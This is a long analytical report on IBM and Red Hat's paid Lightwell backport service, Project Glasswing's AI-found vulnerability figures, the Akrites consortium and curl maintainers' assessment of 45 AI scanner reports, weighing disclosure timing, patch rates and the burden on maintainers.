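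If all eleven early adopters paid the higher price, IBM would receive $55 million a year, about 1% of its commitment. It evidently expects many more customers, since it told investors in July that Lightwell helped open up a multibillion-dollar market. IBM has not published Lightwell's revenue. In October Krishna told analysts that growth in Red Hat's bookings had returned to the high teens (Kovar, 2026, *IBM's Enterprise AI Bet Is Paying Off*), but that figure covers everything Red Hat sells.

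### Why companies stay on old versions

An open-source project usually fixes a flaw in its latest version and tells users to upgrade. The new version often brings other changes, such as renamed or deleted functions, so a company may have to rewrite some of its own code and retest the whole application. Red Hat's *Lightwell* also mentions certification, promises to customers and limited release windows. Many companies therefore "pin" a package by telling their build tools to use one exact version.

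Large companies can have many pinned versions. Julio Guijarro, a chief technology officer at Red Hat, told The Stack that some customers have the same library hundreds of times in different versions and variants. IBM's *Lightwell* (2026) cites an average of 581 vulnerabilities per audited codebase. Many are probably harmless where they are, but someone has to work out which ones.

A backport lets a company fix a flaw without upgrading. Suppose an application uses version 2.4 of a Java library that unpacks uploaded files. The library's developers discover that a specially made file can overwrite other files, and they add a check in version 4.2. The new lines won't work in version 2.4 because they call functions that did not exist then. An engineer has to:

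1. find out whether version 2.4 has the flaw, and where;
2. write an equivalent check using the functions in version 2.4;
3. run the library's tests, and confirm that a malicious file no longer works;
4. build the result as a separate, patched release of version 2.4.

The company then changes the version number in its build file. It still has to test the application, but only for the effects of a few new lines instead of several years of changes. IBM had already reserved backports for paying customers when it fixed the Nomad flaw in May.

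Each old version may need its own backport, so the work multiplies quickly. Counting each version separately also makes Lightwell's catalogue look larger than it is. IBM (2026) launched the service commercially on 8 July with more than 6,500 repaired "dependencies", but in August it described the same 6,500 as package versions. One library repaired in 20 versions would count 20 times, so the figure does not show how many libraries or flaws Red Hat has dealt with.

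IBM expects the catalogue to grow from thousands of packages to millions. It had passed 8,000 by 4 August and had been growing by about 55 a day. At that rate, it would take almost 50 years to reach one million. Hicks has talked hypothetically about adding 10,000 a week, which would bring it to one million in about two years.

Backports have a drawback for the customer too. Red Hat's *Scope of Coverage* excludes performance improvements, new features and fixes for ordinary bugs from Lightwell Network. A company that relies on backports for years will miss these, and its eventual upgrade will be harder. The service is also not entirely new. FOSS Force's *Lightwell* (2026) compares it to one from TuxCare, which has long supplied patches for software that its developers no longer support.

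### From a customer's report to a signed package

Poireault (2026), in *Red Hat's Lightwell Project Remediates 400 Open-Source Vulnerabilities*, sets out seven steps for the premium tier:

1. A customer reports a flaw in a particular package or version.
2. Red Hat triages the report, checks whether the flaw applies to that version and decides how to fix it.
3. Red Hat writes a patch or backport for the exact version.
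4. It coordinates with the original project so that the fix is technically acceptable there.
5. It builds the corrected package on its own machines.
6. It signs the package and records how it was built.
7. The customer installs the package.

The signature lets the customer confirm that the package came from Red Hat and that nobody has altered it since. It does not show that the patch is correct, which depends on the work in steps 2 and 3.

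Máirín Duffy, a Red Hat engineer, told the podcast Open Source Security (2026) that AI agents handle routine triage, fixes and backports, and pass difficult cases to human specialists. Hicks said Red Hat also has to do the "uncomfortable work" of building exploits. Exploits are a good way to test a patch, because they should succeed on the old package and fail on the new one. Red Hat then also has to secure the working attack code.

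Putting a fix into production may be the slowest step. Gunnar Hellekson, who runs Lightwell, warned on Red Hat's blog that a customer might get a certified fix in 24 hours and then take six to nine months to deploy it. Such a delay would limit what Lightwell can achieve by itself. He advised companies to join the basic tier first and automate their testing before paying for the premium one.

IBM has recruited partners to help with the delay before clients install fixes. Palo Alto Networks provides virtual patching, in which network equipment blocks attacks on a flaw while the software remains unpatched. Deloitte supplies engineers who help clients test and install fixes, according to IBM (2026).

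The volume of patches may become a problem. Hicks told CRN that within about three months Lightwell might be producing as many patches as customers could understand. He recommended filtering them with IBM Concert, because it can read the data Red Hat publishes on which flaws are exploitable. IBM would then be charging customers for both the patches and help in choosing among them.

### Network and Clearinghouse

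Lightwell Network is a store of repaired packages. Customers connect their build tools to it alongside the public sources they already use. Clearinghouse customers get the same store and can also request specific repairs.

| | Lightwell Network | Lightwell Clearinghouse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Price per account | Slightly under $1 million | About $5 million |
| Who can join | Any organisation, since 8 July | Selected financial firms from July, other eligible organisations since 6 October |
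| Who chooses what to fix | Red Hat | Red Hat, plus customers' requests within an agreed scope |
| Undisclosed flaws | No service for reporting them | Customers can report them under an embargo, and Red Hat verifies them and coordinates disclosure |
| Support | Help with access, but not with installing patches | A technical account manager |

IBM at first called the premium tier Clearinghouse Premier, and planned to extend it from finance to government, healthcare and telecommunications. When it became generally available in October, *Red Hat's Lightwell Doesn't Wait for Upstream Maintainers to Act* (Rudra, 2026) reported that any enterprise could now sign up. But in November Red Hat still described Clearinghouse as "selective" and offered it only to "eligible organizations".

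The companies have been less clear about who receives fixes for undisclosed flaws. Red Hat wrote that when one premium member meets a threat, it clears the fix "across the entire network" under embargo. Hicks likewise described Network customers seeing an embargoed patch appear and applying it. But Rudra lists early notice as a premium-tier benefit. Perhaps both tiers receive the patch and only premium members learn in advance what it is for.

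On 4 August, IBM (2026) offered Lightwell free of charge to more than 185 research universities and 100 non-governmental organisations and think tanks in the United States. They get the repaired packages and some help installing them. At list price, 285 Network subscriptions would cost close to $285 million a year, but the offer should cost IBM far less because the patches already exist. The offer does not cover small companies, which probably cannot afford the $1 million price, or universities in other countries.

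### The 400 flaws in Java libraries

On 6 October, IBM (2026) announced that Lightwell had found and repaired more than 400 previously unknown vulnerabilities in widely used Java libraries. Starting with Java made sense because banks use it heavily and often pin their versions. Rudra reported that Python, JavaScript and .NET were next, although IBM had said in July that the catalogue already included Python packages.

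If the claim is right, Lightwell sped up considerably over the summer. In August IBM had counted fixes for 64 previously undisclosed vulnerabilities. An increase from 64 to 400 in nine weeks is more than five a day, provided IBM counted the same way both times.

Outsiders can't check this. *Java library vulnerabilities* (Pogorelec, 2026) pointed out that IBM did not name the libraries or publish any CVE numbers, severity ratings or time frame. IBM also did not say how many patches it had submitted to the original projects or how many they had accepted. As a result, none of the 400 can be matched to a public identifier or an accepted patch. Some may well have a CVE, since a project could have published one without mentioning Lightwell. In July, Red Hat's documentation page for Lightwell Network listed no current security advisories.

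The severity of the 400 flaws matters. Elsewhere in the same announcement, IBM called them "bugs" and stressed that AI agents can combine several lower-risk weaknesses into a serious attack. That is true, as the Preview's chain of flaws in the Linux kernel showed, but it could also be a reason to count many small flaws that no one would otherwise have announced.

It isn't clear who found them either. IBM credited itself and Red Hat. In July, however, Duffy said that early customers were bringing Red Hat vulnerabilities they had found, and that Red Hat was scanning mainly its own products. Some of those customers had Mythos, and JPMorganChase had been a Glasswing partner from the start. Some of the 400 may therefore have come from customers' searches with Mythos. Red Hat declined in May to say whether it was taking part in Glasswing, but it now lists the programme among the efforts it is joining.

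IBM had good reason not to disclose flaws that the original projects had not yet fixed, but it could safely have published a list of the patches they had accepted. That list would have shown how much of Lightwell's work had reached the public.

### Who is protected first

Guijarro told The Stack that Red Hat fixes code first for paying members and then upstream. In his CRN interview, Hicks explained that a few years ago developers could discuss a flaw openly while they fixed it, because writing an exploit was often very hard. He said AI has made it easy, so Red Hat now wants to "get patches out first" within "smaller trusted circles" and publish later.

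Coordinated disclosure ordinarily includes a period of secrecy before a fix exists. Lightwell adds a second period, when the fix exists but only some users can install it. Everyone else still runs the flawed library, including any volunteers who wrote it.

Red Hat's answer is its "upstream-always" policy, under which it submits security fixes to the original project. Guijarro compared the choice to the one Linux users have always had between paying for support and waiting for free patches. The argument has some merit, because if customers' money pays for finding and fixing a flaw that would otherwise have stayed in the code for years, people who pay nothing are better off too, even if they have to wait.

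How much paying customers benefit depends on how long Red Hat waits before publishing a fix, which it hasn't settled. The Stack reported that Red Hat was trying to balance customers' need for time against the risk of attacks, while satisfying regulators. Hellekson's figures show how hard this is. If Red Hat waits for a bank that needs six months to install a patch, the public is exposed for six months. If it publishes after a few days, slow customers get little benefit from early access.

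Red Hat also describes the order in two ways that seem to conflict. In the seven steps, it coordinates with the original project before it builds the package, but Hellekson wrote that premium customers put fixes into production "before contributing those patches back upstream". Both can be true if Red Hat consults the maintainers privately and submits the public patch later. However, a maintainer who knows about a flaw may not want to leave other users exposed while banks update.

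Red Hat has done something similar before. In *McGrath*, a reader's comment on the news site LWN, kpfleming (2023) explained that Red Hat shipped important and critical fixes to paying customers before they appeared in CentOS Stream, the public development version of its Linux distribution. But CentOS Stream is Red Hat's own product, while with Lightwell the people who wait for fixes are users of other people's software.

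Early distribution can also make the wait more dangerous. Lightwell customers receive source code as well as finished packages, so they can often work out a flaw by comparing the repaired library with the public one. If Red Hat includes fixes for undisclosed flaws in the general store, every subscriber, including up to 285 universities, charities and think tanks, could find those flaws, and one careless or dishonest employee could leak them. Red Hat could avoid this by restricting such fixes to a few premium members, but this would make early access more exclusive.

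### Private fixes and the original project

Duffy herself made the case against private patches. If a vendor repairs a library for its customers and the library's own developers then fix the problem differently, the customers are left with a fork, a version that has diverged from the original, and every later update has to account for the difference. Mehran Farimani, chief executive of the security company RapidFort, warned in June against responses that "fragment the ecosystem behind proprietary walls". He didn't name Lightwell, and his company sells products in this market too.

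Submitting each fix upstream reduces the risk. Red Hat also has a commercial reason to do so, because its coverage terms commit it to maintaining a fix until the project accepts a suitable one. Badani told The Stack that the company does not want to own forks.

But Red Hat can only promise to submit a patch. Josh Bressers, the podcast's host, who used to work on security at Red Hat, recalled that projects often rejected patches he thought were correct and fixed the flaws their own way. Maintainers also have limited time. Curl's lead developer took no security reports in July because the people handling them were burnt out. Several hundred good patches are more useful to maintainers than several hundred bad reports, but maintainers still have to review each patch.

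Many backports may never go upstream. Red Hat's terms refer to submitting fixes to "current" projects, and a project that has stopped supporting, say, version 2.4 has no reason to release a new 2.4. The public would get the fix in the latest version, while the backport would stay in Lightwell's store. Users who can't upgrade and can't pay would remain exposed after disclosure, when attackers know about the flaw.

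### A store of undisclosed flaws

A service that collects unpatched flaws from banks is an obvious target for criminals and foreign intelligence agencies. Lightwell's records could include descriptions of flaws no one else knows about, exploits written to test the patches, and requests showing which bank runs which vulnerable version. Those requests would save an attacker a lot of reconnaissance.

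Red Hat restricts entry to Clearinghouse and anonymizes customers' requests before other members see them. These are sensible precautions against prying members, but they would not help if an intruder reached Red Hat's own records. People outside the membership may also learn of vulnerabilities in advance, since the work with Deloitte includes "pre-disclosure vulnerability handovers".

Sending fixes upstream helps here, because a flaw loses most of its value to a thief once users have patched it. But the longer Red Hat reserves fixes for its customers before sending them upstream, the more undisclosed flaws it holds at any one time.

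A store of unpatched flaws like this is hard to avoid. Anthropic also knows of many unpatched flaws, as does any organisation that handles disclosure for many projects.

### Akrites, the shared alternative

On 25 June, the Linux Foundation (2026) announced Akrites, a joint effort to fix vulnerabilities in critical open-source software. Its founders include IBM, Red Hat, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, JPMorganChase and Citi. A shared response team is meant to give maintainers a single point of contact, so that they no longer receive the same report from several companies or conflicting patches for the same flaw. Infosecurity magazine reported that Akrites would go live in September.

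Akrites' members support it with engineers and money, and Alpha-Omega, one of the groups that Anthropic supported in April, provides the seed funding. Alpha-Omega relies on corporate grants. The Linux Foundation has announced $12.5 million in grants for open-source security from companies including Anthropic and Amazon. That is far less than Lightwell's $5 billion, though the comparison is rough because IBM has not said what its figure includes.

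No one has to subscribe to get the fixes. They go back to each project "on maintainers' terms", and from there to everyone who uses it. If a critical package has no active maintainer, Akrites will release fixes itself as "maintainer of last resort".

This last provision alarmed some developers. On 31 July, Eli Schwartz wrote on the oss-security mailing list that Akrites would take over if projects did not fix their software "fast enough". David Wheeler replied by pointing to the announcement, which supports him because it limits the role to packages without an active maintainer. But the announcement does not define "active", so it is unclear whether a volunteer who takes a month off would still count.

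Akrites may not treat all users equally either. It keeps flaws confidential until disclosure, and it has promised to help critical infrastructure install patches before attackers can target vulnerable systems. JPMorganChase's security chief, Pat Opet, wanted to measure success by "patch deployment, not patch publication". Some banks and power companies may need a fix before publication to install it before an attacker can use the published details. Unlike Lightwell's customers, who pay $5 million for access, they would qualify because of what they run. That is easier to justify, since an attack on a power grid harms people who never chose its software.

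For abandoned packages, Akrites has promised fixes only to the latest version, which is of little use to a bank stuck on version 2.4. Lightwell meets that need by backporting fixes to older versions. It is reasonable to charge for backports because they take a lot of work and mostly benefit the company that put off upgrading.

Red Hat could answer much of the criticism by passing each newly found flaw to Akrites at once and selling only the backports, released on the day the public fix comes out. Its customers would still get patches for their old versions, but no longer before everyone else. Duffy said she was sure Akrites would play a role in the wider effort to secure open source. In October, however, IBM was still promising to maintain "embargo protections for Clearinghouse participants".

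## Findings and fixes from Project Glasswing, May to December 2026

Lightwell is one response to a shortage of fixes, which outsiders can measure only for open-source software. Anthropic scans open-source projects itself and publishes how many flaws it has found, how many it has reported and how many it knows maintainers have patched. In the other half of Glasswing, partners search their own code. Much less is public about this work, and IBM has published no results from it.

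### What partners found in their own code

Anthropic reported on 22 May that the partners had found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities after one month, an average of around 200 for each of the about 50 partners. Several partners said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before.

The total is hard to interpret because one passage of the report credits it to the partners alone, while the opening credits it to Anthropic and the partners together. The difference could be large, because Anthropic's own scans had produced 6,202 candidates of the same severity. The report also doesn't specify who rated the partners' flaws or how many of them the partners had fixed.

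Some partners were clearly fixing many flaws. Palo Alto Networks' latest release contained over five times as many patches as usual, and Microsoft expected its patch numbers to keep growing for some time. Patch counts are better evidence than counts of findings, since customers can install a patch, but they don't show how many flaws were left.

Companies can repair their own code quickly. In three weeks, customers of Claude Security, Anthropic's code-scanning product, patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities using Claude Opus 4.7, a generally available model. By then, Anthropic knew of only 97 patches for all the open-source flaws it had reported. Anthropic attributed the difference to customers fixing their own software, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers and coordinated disclosure. This explanation is plausible, though Anthropic did not say how serious the 2,100 flaws were.

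In June Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). This roughly quadrupled the membership, so the figure of ten thousand dates from before about three-quarters of the members joined.

### The projection of nearly 3,900 serious flaws

The best-known number from the open-source scans, "nearly 3,900" high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities, was a projection. When IBM announced Lightwell, it cited the number as a count of flaws identified.

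By 22 May, Claude Mythos Preview had scanned more than 1,000 projects and produced 23,019 candidates, of which it rated 6,202 as high or critical. Reviewers, nearly all from outside security firms, had examined 1,752 of those 6,202. They found that 1,587 were real and that 1,094, or 62.4%, were as serious as high or critical. Anthropic applied that percentage to the whole group:

6,202 × (1,094 ÷ 1,752) ≈ 3,873

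Reviewers had confirmed 1,094 serious flaws. The other 2,800 or so were an estimate of how many they would find among the candidates they had not yet examined, assuming they would confirm those at the same rate. The estimate is too high if reviewers started with the most convincing candidates. It could also be too low, because it leaves out any serious flaws that the model had rated too low.

Maintainers knew about far fewer. Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 serious flaws to them, and they had patched 75.

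### From candidate to patch

The latest figures on Anthropic's dashboard are from 2 November. They cover flaws of all severities and every Claude model that Anthropic has used for this work, including early and later Mythos models. In the table, the May figures for reviews come from SecurityWeek's *Anthropic*, and those for reports and patches come from the first version of Anthropic's dashboard.

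| Step | 22 May | 2 November | Share on 2 November |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude produces a candidate | 23,019 | 37,966 | |
| An outside firm reviews it | 1,900 | 6,376 | 16.8% of candidates |
| The firm judges it valid | 1,726 | 6,009 | 94.2% of reviewed findings |
| Anthropic reports it after review | 467 | 1,862 | 31.0% of valid findings |
| Anthropic reports it without review | 1,129 | 3,225 | 8.5% of candidates |
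| All reports to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 | 13.4% of candidates |
| Maintainers patch it | 97 | 629 | 12.4% of reports |

Anthropic's reviewers confirmed 6,009 findings as valid, but the company had reported only 31% of them through the review process. Some of the rest were already known, and Anthropic may have reported others directly, but many are still waiting to be reported. Dividing the 5,087 total reports by the 6,009 valid findings would give a misleading rate of 85%, because most reports skip the review.

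Maintainers are patching flaws more slowly than Anthropic is reporting them. Between the two dates, Anthropic reported about 3,500 more flaws and maintainers patched 532 more. The share of reported flaws with a patch rose from 6% to 12%, but the number without one grew from about 1,500 to almost 4,500.

Review is falling behind too. The outside firms examined about 27 findings a day over this period, while Claude produced about 91 new candidates. In June Patrick Garrity, a researcher at VulnCheck, estimated in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* that Anthropic would need about 2.4 years to work through its backlog. At the average pace of reporting since then, the 32,900 candidates it had not reported by November would take more than four years to report. This overstates the work, because many of them will turn out to be false or duplicates, but the backlog is certainly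 growing.

The low patch rate makes the danger look greater than it is, because maintainers seem to fix the worst flaws first. In May they had patched 14% of the serious flaws reported to them and only 2% of the others.

### What the 94.2% covers

The 94.2% applies only to the reviewed findings and cannot be used to estimate how many of the 37,966 candidates are real vulnerabilities. A candidate is any distinct crash or suspected flaw before anyone has checked it. The reviewed findings are not a random sample of the candidates, because Anthropic gives priority to those that look most serious. A serious finding may come with a working exploit, which makes it easier to confirm than a vague suspicion about a minor one.

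Findings counted as "valid" also include flaws that someone had already reported and flaws that the maintainers are unlikely to fix, for example because an attacker could not normally reach the faulty code. Anthropic acknowledges that firms can make mistakes and says the number of patches is a more reliable measure, though a slow one.

Many of the flaws it has published are memory errors, in which a program reads or writes outside the memory set aside for it. A reviewer can often reproduce the resulting crash, which proves that the bug is real. It is harder to determine whether an attacker could exploit the bug, and maintainers may disagree.

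Maintainers seem to consider the flaws less serious than Claude does. In September, Garrity (2026) compared their ratings with Claude's in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. Of the findings that both had assessed, Claude had rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers had rated 51.3% that way.

The selection of findings explains part of that gap. In May the Preview had rated only 27% of its open-source candidates as high or critical, so a group in which 91.5% have those ratings is far from typical. Reviewers who select the highest ratings also select some that are too high by chance, and would downgrade some findings even if Claude's ratings were right on average. Selection probably doesn't explain the whole gap of 40 percentage points. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) introduced a scanner whose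 reports, the company admits, can overstate severity.

### 217 fixes or 629

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), which Garrity published on 9 November, reported 217 fixes, while the dashboard showed 629 for the same date. Garrity's figure comes from Anthropic's disclosure ledger, a list of findings that Anthropic has reported or plans to report. Each entry starts as a digital fingerprint, like the one for the Nomad flaw, and gains detail as disclosure proceeds.

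| Status in the ledger | Entries | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Disclosed to the maintainers | 4,866 | 66.2% |
| Duplicate | 1,654 | 22.5% |
| Withdrawn | 419 | 5.7% |
| Fixed | 217 | 3.0% |
| Not yet disclosed to the maintainers | 193 | 2.6% |
| Total | 7,349 | 100% |

The disclosed and fixed entries in the ledger add up to 5,083, almost the same as the 5,087 flaws that Anthropic had reported according to the dashboard. About 412 of the patched flaws must therefore still be marked "disclosed" in the ledger.

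Anthropic's definitions may explain the difference between the dashboard and the ledger. The dashboard counts a flaw as patched as soon as a patch appears after the report. The ledger shows the project and the type of bug only when the disclosure window closes, usually about 45 days after the patch. If entries change to "fixed" only then, the ledger will always lag behind the dashboard.

But a 45-day lag can't explain the whole gap. The dashboard showed 421 patches when Garrity checked it in early September. All of those patches were more than 45 days old by 2 November, yet the ledger had only 217 fixed entries. Anthropic must have extended the wait for many of them or been slow to update the ledger. In June, Garrity had already found ten undisclosed entries past the 90-day deadline.

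So 629 is the better estimate of how many flaws maintainers have patched, and 217 is closer to the number outsiders can check. Garrity's claim that only 15 more fixes arrived between September and November is misleading, since the dashboard's count rose by 208. His own research also suggests a higher total, because he found 442 CVEs he could attribute to Anthropic, and projects normally publish a CVE when they have a fix.

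VulnCheck also misreads the duplicates. In the ledger, "duplicate" means that a finding was the same bug as another of Anthropic's own. If others already knew about the bug, Anthropic marks the entry as withdrawn. Garrity took the rise in duplicates from two to 1,654 in two months as a sign that other people were finding the flaws while Anthropic held them back.

Duplicate reports may have made more work for maintainers. According to Poireault, Anthropic said in October that it had sent them nearly 5,000 unreviewed reports. In November the dashboard showed only 3,225, because Anthropic had found that many reports were duplicates and stopped counting them. The drop of about 1,700 is close to the rise in duplicates, so roughly a third of the unreviewed reports probably described a bug that Anthropic had also reported separately, and maintainers had to spot the duplicate or fix the same bug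 twice.

Other evidence better supports Garrity's concern about delay. In his September analysis, he identified 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. In another case, the startup AISLE found a flaw in OpenSSL and supplied a fix well before Anthropic reported it. If other defenders can find these flaws while Anthropic's reports are pending, attackers can also find them.

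Several percentages in the coverage are wrong or easy to misunderstand:

- Poireault wrote that Anthropic had reported "almost 13%" of 5,276 relevant vulnerabilities, or 4,866. That is 92% of 5,276. The 13% is the share of all 37,966 candidates.
- He also described the 5,276 as validated, although Anthropic sent most of its reports without review.
- He put the 217 fixes at less than 0.5% of all findings. The share is 0.57%, or 1.7% using the dashboard's 629 patches.
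- VulnCheck gave the duplicates as 4.4% of all findings. Only findings in the ledger can have that status, and they make up 22.5% of it. One of VulnCheck's tables also lists 1,670 duplicates, but the ledger's categories add up to 7,349 only with 1,654.

VulnCheck's broader case against Glasswing is that the 442 CVEs are only about 0.5% of those published in 2026, and that attackers are known to have exploited just two. One was in Ghost, a publishing platform, and let anyone read a site's database without logging in. The small share fairly counters the more dramatic claims made for the programme, but the count leaves out most of the flaws partners fixed in their own products. The low exploitation is harder to interpret, because it could mean that the flaws were of little use to attackers or that users got the patches in time.

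The German site KIberblick points out in *Glasswing* (2026) that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and so has a product to promote. KIberblick checked the numbers itself and reached a similar verdict on the 217.

### Anthropic's explanations for the shortage of patches

In May Anthropic said so few flaws had patches because it was early in the 90-day disclosure period, some maintainers patched flaws without announcing it, and the people who handle vulnerabilities were already overloaded.

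The first reason was sound in May but no longer holds, because all 1,596 flaws reported by 22 May had passed the 90-day mark by late August. Even if all 629 patches on the November dashboard were for those flaws, they would cover only 39% of them. The true share may be somewhat higher once duplicates are removed from the 1,596, or much lower if many of the patches were for later reports.

Unannounced patches surely account for some of the shortfall. Anthropic uses Claude to look for them and will miss some. Advisories don't help estimate how many it misses, because a project can issue an advisory before it has a patch, and a single flaw can have both a CVE and a GitHub advisory. The dashboard can therefore show 733 identifiers but only 629 patches.

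The shortage of people is the most convincing explanation, and it affects every stage. Anthropic calls independent review the step that limits its rate of disclosure, but thousands of findings have passed review without reaching maintainers by that route. Anthropic says it considers how many reports a project is already receiving before it sends more. This limits the maintainers' workload but leaves them unaware of flaws that Anthropic knows are real. Of the reports it had sent by November, 71% had received a response.

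The shortage also means that the real average time to patch a serious flaw was probably much longer than Anthropic's figure of two weeks. That figure could include only patched flaws, and in May most flaws, including those that take longest to fix, were still unpatched.

As well as offering reports, Anthropic announced a $35 million fund for open-source security on 21 August, which The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026) describes as credits. Credits could help a project use AI to sort reports and draft patches, but they do not pay volunteers to review the results.

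### A scanner that skips human review

On 8 October Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, a free service that scans open-source projects at their maintainers' request and sends the maintainers Claude's findings without human review. Skipping the review removes one bottleneck, but the maintainers, who are often the next bottleneck, must then check the findings themselves.

Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* describes a scanning service for established projects that matter to infrastructure or users' security and can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. Maintainers can tell Anthropic which parts to test and how to rate severity, and they can pause the reports or leave. *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (Pogorelec, 2026) adds that unreviewed findings have no fixed 90-day deadline, although one may start if Anthropic later confirms a flaw.

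Professional testers examined 97 early findings of high or critical severity from 48 projects. They judged that 85 met Anthropic's standard for disclosure, 11 were real but duplicates, and one was invalid. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation told Pogorelec that Anthropic's reports, including raw model output, were as good as those from people and sometimes better. He found them most useful when they included a working exploit.

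This test excluded low- and medium-severity findings, which are the most likely to waste a maintainer's time. The first detailed public account of such findings came from the curl project.

### Curl's 45 reports

The maintainers of curl were already struggling when it joined. On 20 October, its lead developer wrote that an "avalanche" of vulnerability reports had brought all the key maintainers close to the limit of what they could manage (Stenberg, 2026, *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*). From 26 October, curl would accept reports of low- and medium-severity vulnerabilities only in public, so that anyone could help assess and fix them. Over 90% of submissions in recent years had been below high severity.

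The change makes public the flaws that the maintainers consider minor, so an attacker can read about them before a patch exists. The risk is greater if the initial rating is wrong or if several minor flaws combine into a serious one. But keeping every report private would have left all the work to the few people who were already overloaded.

Two days later, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *ignore the slop* that AI-assisted reports were typically accurate, if much too long. The main problem was no longer bad reports, which a project can reject quickly, but correct ones that it must act on. He also rejected the suggestion that curl should ignore reports produced with AI, because a real vulnerability endangers users however someone found it.

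Curl nevertheless asked to join OSS Scanner in late October. Stenberg reasoned that if Anthropic did not report the flaws, other people with capable models probably would, one at a time. On 5 November, Anthropic sent 45 claimed vulnerabilities and 23 ordinary bugs in a single email. It rated one of the 45 as medium severity and the rest as low.

The numbers that reached the press were provisional. VulnCheck and Infosecurity Magazine reported that of 34 findings, 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were of low severity. The other nine were still awaiting assessment, so the maintainers had decided only 25 cases. On 18 November Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gave the verdicts on all 45:

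| Verdict | Findings | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 | 11% |
| Ordinary bug | 36 | 80% |
| Not a bug | 3 | 7% |
| Completely wrong | 1 | 2% |

The completely wrong report recommended replacing safe code with a version that would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about. A project that applied Claude's patches automatically could have become less secure.

The 11% success rate is far below the dashboard's 94.2% because the two measure different things. Claude found a real problem in 41 of the 45 cases, or 91%, which is close to the dashboard's figure, but it wrongly called most of them vulnerabilities. Stenberg concluded that the reports were of high quality but that Claude used that label far too readily. About 43% of the vulnerability reports curl received earlier in the year described ordinary bugs.

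Curl is a harsh test in some ways, because it was already so heavily audited that few serious flaws were likely to remain. The maintainers had also begun to apply a stricter standard for low-severity vulnerabilities, and some of the 36 bugs might have met the old one. The outside firms, which concentrate on findings that Claude rates as more serious, had not checked these reports. The result is therefore a poor guide to the reviewed findings on the dashboard, but it is a reasonable warning about the thousands of minor candidates that nobody has reviewed.

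It also shows that a clean scan is weak evidence that code has no flaws. On 24 August Stenberg had written that Mythos reported nothing more to find in curl and that OpenAI's security tool listed no problems. *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (Fort, 2026) reports that within days AISLE found six flaws that received CVEs. AISLE sells a competing tool, so it had a commercial reason to publicise this. Ten weeks later, Anthropic's scanner found five more flaws. Stenberg didn't know which model it used, so the improvement might come from a newer model, a different method or the reporting of smaller problems.

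### The cost to maintainers

Stenberg filed the 45 reports over several days to ease the load on the team, and the maintainers worked hard until each had an initial verdict. Some of Claude's suggested patches were almost exactly right, but more often someone had to read an overlong report, work out what was wrong and write the fix. By 18 November, 13 days after the email, 11 of the bugs were still open.

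That means curl had dealt with about 30 of the 41 real problems in under two weeks, which is fast for an overloaded project. Most were ordinary bugs whose fixes need no security advisory, so Anthropic would have to read curl's code to find the fixes. Fixing these bugs improves the program, though Stenberg noted that bugs found by AI tend to be theoretical and that no user has ever run into them. The time spent fixing them might have done more good elsewhere.

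Garrity is therefore right that Anthropic is shifting work onto maintainers with the scanner. But curl's surge in reports began before curl joined, and the reports came from many people using many tools. If Anthropic stopped reporting flaws, the others would continue. Projects also choose to use the scanner, so the complaint applies more strongly to the duplicates and inflated severity ratings, which Anthropic could reduce before sending reports.

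Checking findings before reporting them seems to help. KIberblick runs a small AI-assisted search and verifies every finding before a maintainer sees it. It has reported 120 findings to 15 projects, and maintainers have fixed 80% of them, compared with 12% of Anthropic's. However, the site is promoting its own service, and 15 projects can handle eight reports each much more easily than curl can handle 45 at once. Anthropic would need far more reviewers to check 38,000 candidates this way, unless it reported only the most important ones.

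Stenberg wrote that it would be reasonable for curl to reconsider taking part in the programme if the findings remained as trivial as the first batch.
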